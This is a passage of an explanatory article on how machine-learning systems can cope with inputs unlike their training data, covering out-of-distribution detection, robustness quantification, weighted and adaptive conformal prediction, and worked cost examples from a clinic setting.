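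Estimating how common an input is in the training distribution, as Aldomà and colleagues recommend, doesn't fully solve the problem either. Suppose familiar and foreign measurements follow bell curves centered on 0 and 2, respectively, each with a standard deviation of 1. The values −2 and 2 are then equally rare among familiar inputs. But if half of all inputs are foreign, a value of 2 has an 88% chance of being foreign, while a value of −2 has a 0.25% chance. To tell the two cases apart, we need to know where the foreign inputs lie.

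Detecting every foreign input would also be the wrong goal. Li and colleagues tested a language model that judges whether one sentence follows from another. It accepted over 95% of the examples from the SNLI collection as familiar, which they count as a failure. But SNLI uses different sentences for the same task, so the model may well answer many of its questions correctly. Similarly, a hospital wants its program to work on slightly blurred scans rather than reject them all. Li and colleagues recommend that models generalise to such mild shifts instead of flagging them.

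### Measuring robustness instead

Another approach avoids estimating how uncertain the model is. *Robustness quantification* measures how wrong the model could be before its answer would change. One version mixes the distribution that the model has learned with a share ε of any other distribution, and finds the smallest ε that can change the answer:

ε = Δ / (1 + Δ).

Here Δ is the difference between the joint probability of seeing this input with the top answer and the joint probability of seeing it with the second answer.

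Suppose a model gives each of two patients a 75% chance of flu and a 25% chance of a cold. The first has symptoms that 4% of patients share, so the joint probabilities are 3% and 1%, and ε is about 2%. The second has symptoms that only 0.04% of patients share, and ε is about 0.02%. The model is equally confident about both patients, but an error about a hundred times smaller could change the second diagnosis.

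*Robustness Quantification and Uncertainty Quantification* (Detavernier and De Bock, 2026) compared this global measure, a local one and six measures of uncertainty on 14 data sets. The local measure changes values inside the model, such as how often flu patients have a fever, but not its structure. Each measure's score was the average accuracy of the remaining answers as the system withheld more and more of them, starting with the least reliable by that measure.

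With naive Bayes, a simple classifier, the local measure scored highest on 6 of the 14 data sets. When the researchers cut the training set to 50 examples and randomly changed 20% of the values in it, the local measure scored highest on 9. In this setting, it scored 89.8% on one set of student results, compared with 86.4% for the best uncertainty measure, but only 91.3% on a set of heart scans, compared with 95.5%. The global measure usually did poorly.

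This supports the idea that robustness holds up better when the training data are poor. It is weaker evidence about unfamiliar kinds of input, because the shift consisted of random errors in the training data, with no new kinds of case. The classifiers were also small, and Detavernier and De Bock leave image networks to future work.

*Robustness and uncertainty* (2025) found no clear winner between the two approaches. A ranking that combined both usually came first or a close second. The 2026 paper also found combinations useful, but neither paper tested combinations on inputs unlike the training data.

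### Conformal methods that adjust

Conformal prediction can correct for some shifts. One method, which Tibshirani and colleagues proposed in 2019, gives more weight to the calibration cases that resemble the new patients. Each case with input x gets the weight

p_new(x) / p_old(x).

Suppose 20% of the patients in a clinic's calibration set are over 70, but the share among its later patients is 60%. If nothing else about the patients changes, each older patient in the calibration set gets a weight of 0.6/0.2 = 3, and each younger one gets 0.4/0.8 = 0.5. The clinic then sets its cut-off using 90% of the total weight instead of 90% of the cases, with a small allowance for the new patient.

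Weighting the calibration cases restores the guarantee if the clinic knows the weights and if the relation between scans and diagnoses has not changed. The clinic can estimate the weights from new scans without waiting for diagnoses. But the method can't help with a type of patient who is absent from the calibration set, because there is no case to weight. If the set includes only one or two such patients, the cut-off depends heavily on them.

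Gibbs and Candès proposed a method in 2021 that doesn't require knowing what has changed. It adjusts the permitted failure rate a after every case. For a target of 10%,

a_next = a + γ × (0.1 − miss),

where miss is 1 if the list lacked the right answer and 0 otherwise. With a step size γ of 0.05, a miss lowers a by 4.5 percentage points, which makes the next list longer. A success raises it by half a point.

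The guarantee follows from simple bookkeeping. If a falls below 0, the system lists every answer and can't miss, so a rises again. If it goes above 1, the system lists nothing and must miss, so a falls. It therefore stays roughly between 0 and 1, which is possible only if misses and successes nearly balance at one in ten. If a starts at 0.1, the share of misses over T cases is within

(0.9 + γ) / (γT)

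of 10%, whatever happens to the data. With γ = 0.05, that is 1.9 percentage points after 1,000 cases but 19 points after 100.

The method needs prompt feedback. If confirmed diagnoses take weeks to arrive, as they did in Kopanitsa's study, a clinic could see many patients with a new disease before the method adjusted its lists. The method also guarantees coverage only on average over time. In the earlier example, it could restore 90% coverage by lengthening everyone's lists until they were right for 97% of familiar patients and 62% of new ones. The lists would then be right for more of the new patients than before, but most of the failures would still be among them.

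### When an imperfect warning is worth having

Rudner and Toner accept that no method is reliable under every shift in the data, but report that methods designed to estimate uncertainty improve on ordinary models in most settings. A detector that misses most of the inputs that differ from the training data can still prevent a lot of harm by catching the rest.

Suppose a clinic receives 1,000 familiar scans and 100 foreign ones, and its program would misread half of the foreign ones. As before, an error costs 100 and a referral to a specialist costs 5. Without a detector, the foreign scans cost 50 × 100 = 5,000. Now add a detector about as good as those in Li and colleagues' test, which flags 40% of the foreign scans and, by mistake, 5% of the familiar ones:

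- 40 foreign scans go to the specialist, at a cost of 200.
- The program answers the other 60 and misreads 30, at a cost of 3,000.
- 50 familiar scans go to the specialist unnecessarily, at a cost of 250.

The total is 3,450, which is 31% less than before. With these figures, the detector is worth using if there are at least 14 foreign scans for every 1,000 familiar ones. Below that, false alarms add more to the total than the detector takes off.

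Rudner and Toner also warn that uncertainty estimates must not create false confidence. If the clinic knows that the foreign scans all come from a new camera, it can send all 100 to the specialist for 500. Relying on the detector would cost almost seven times as much.
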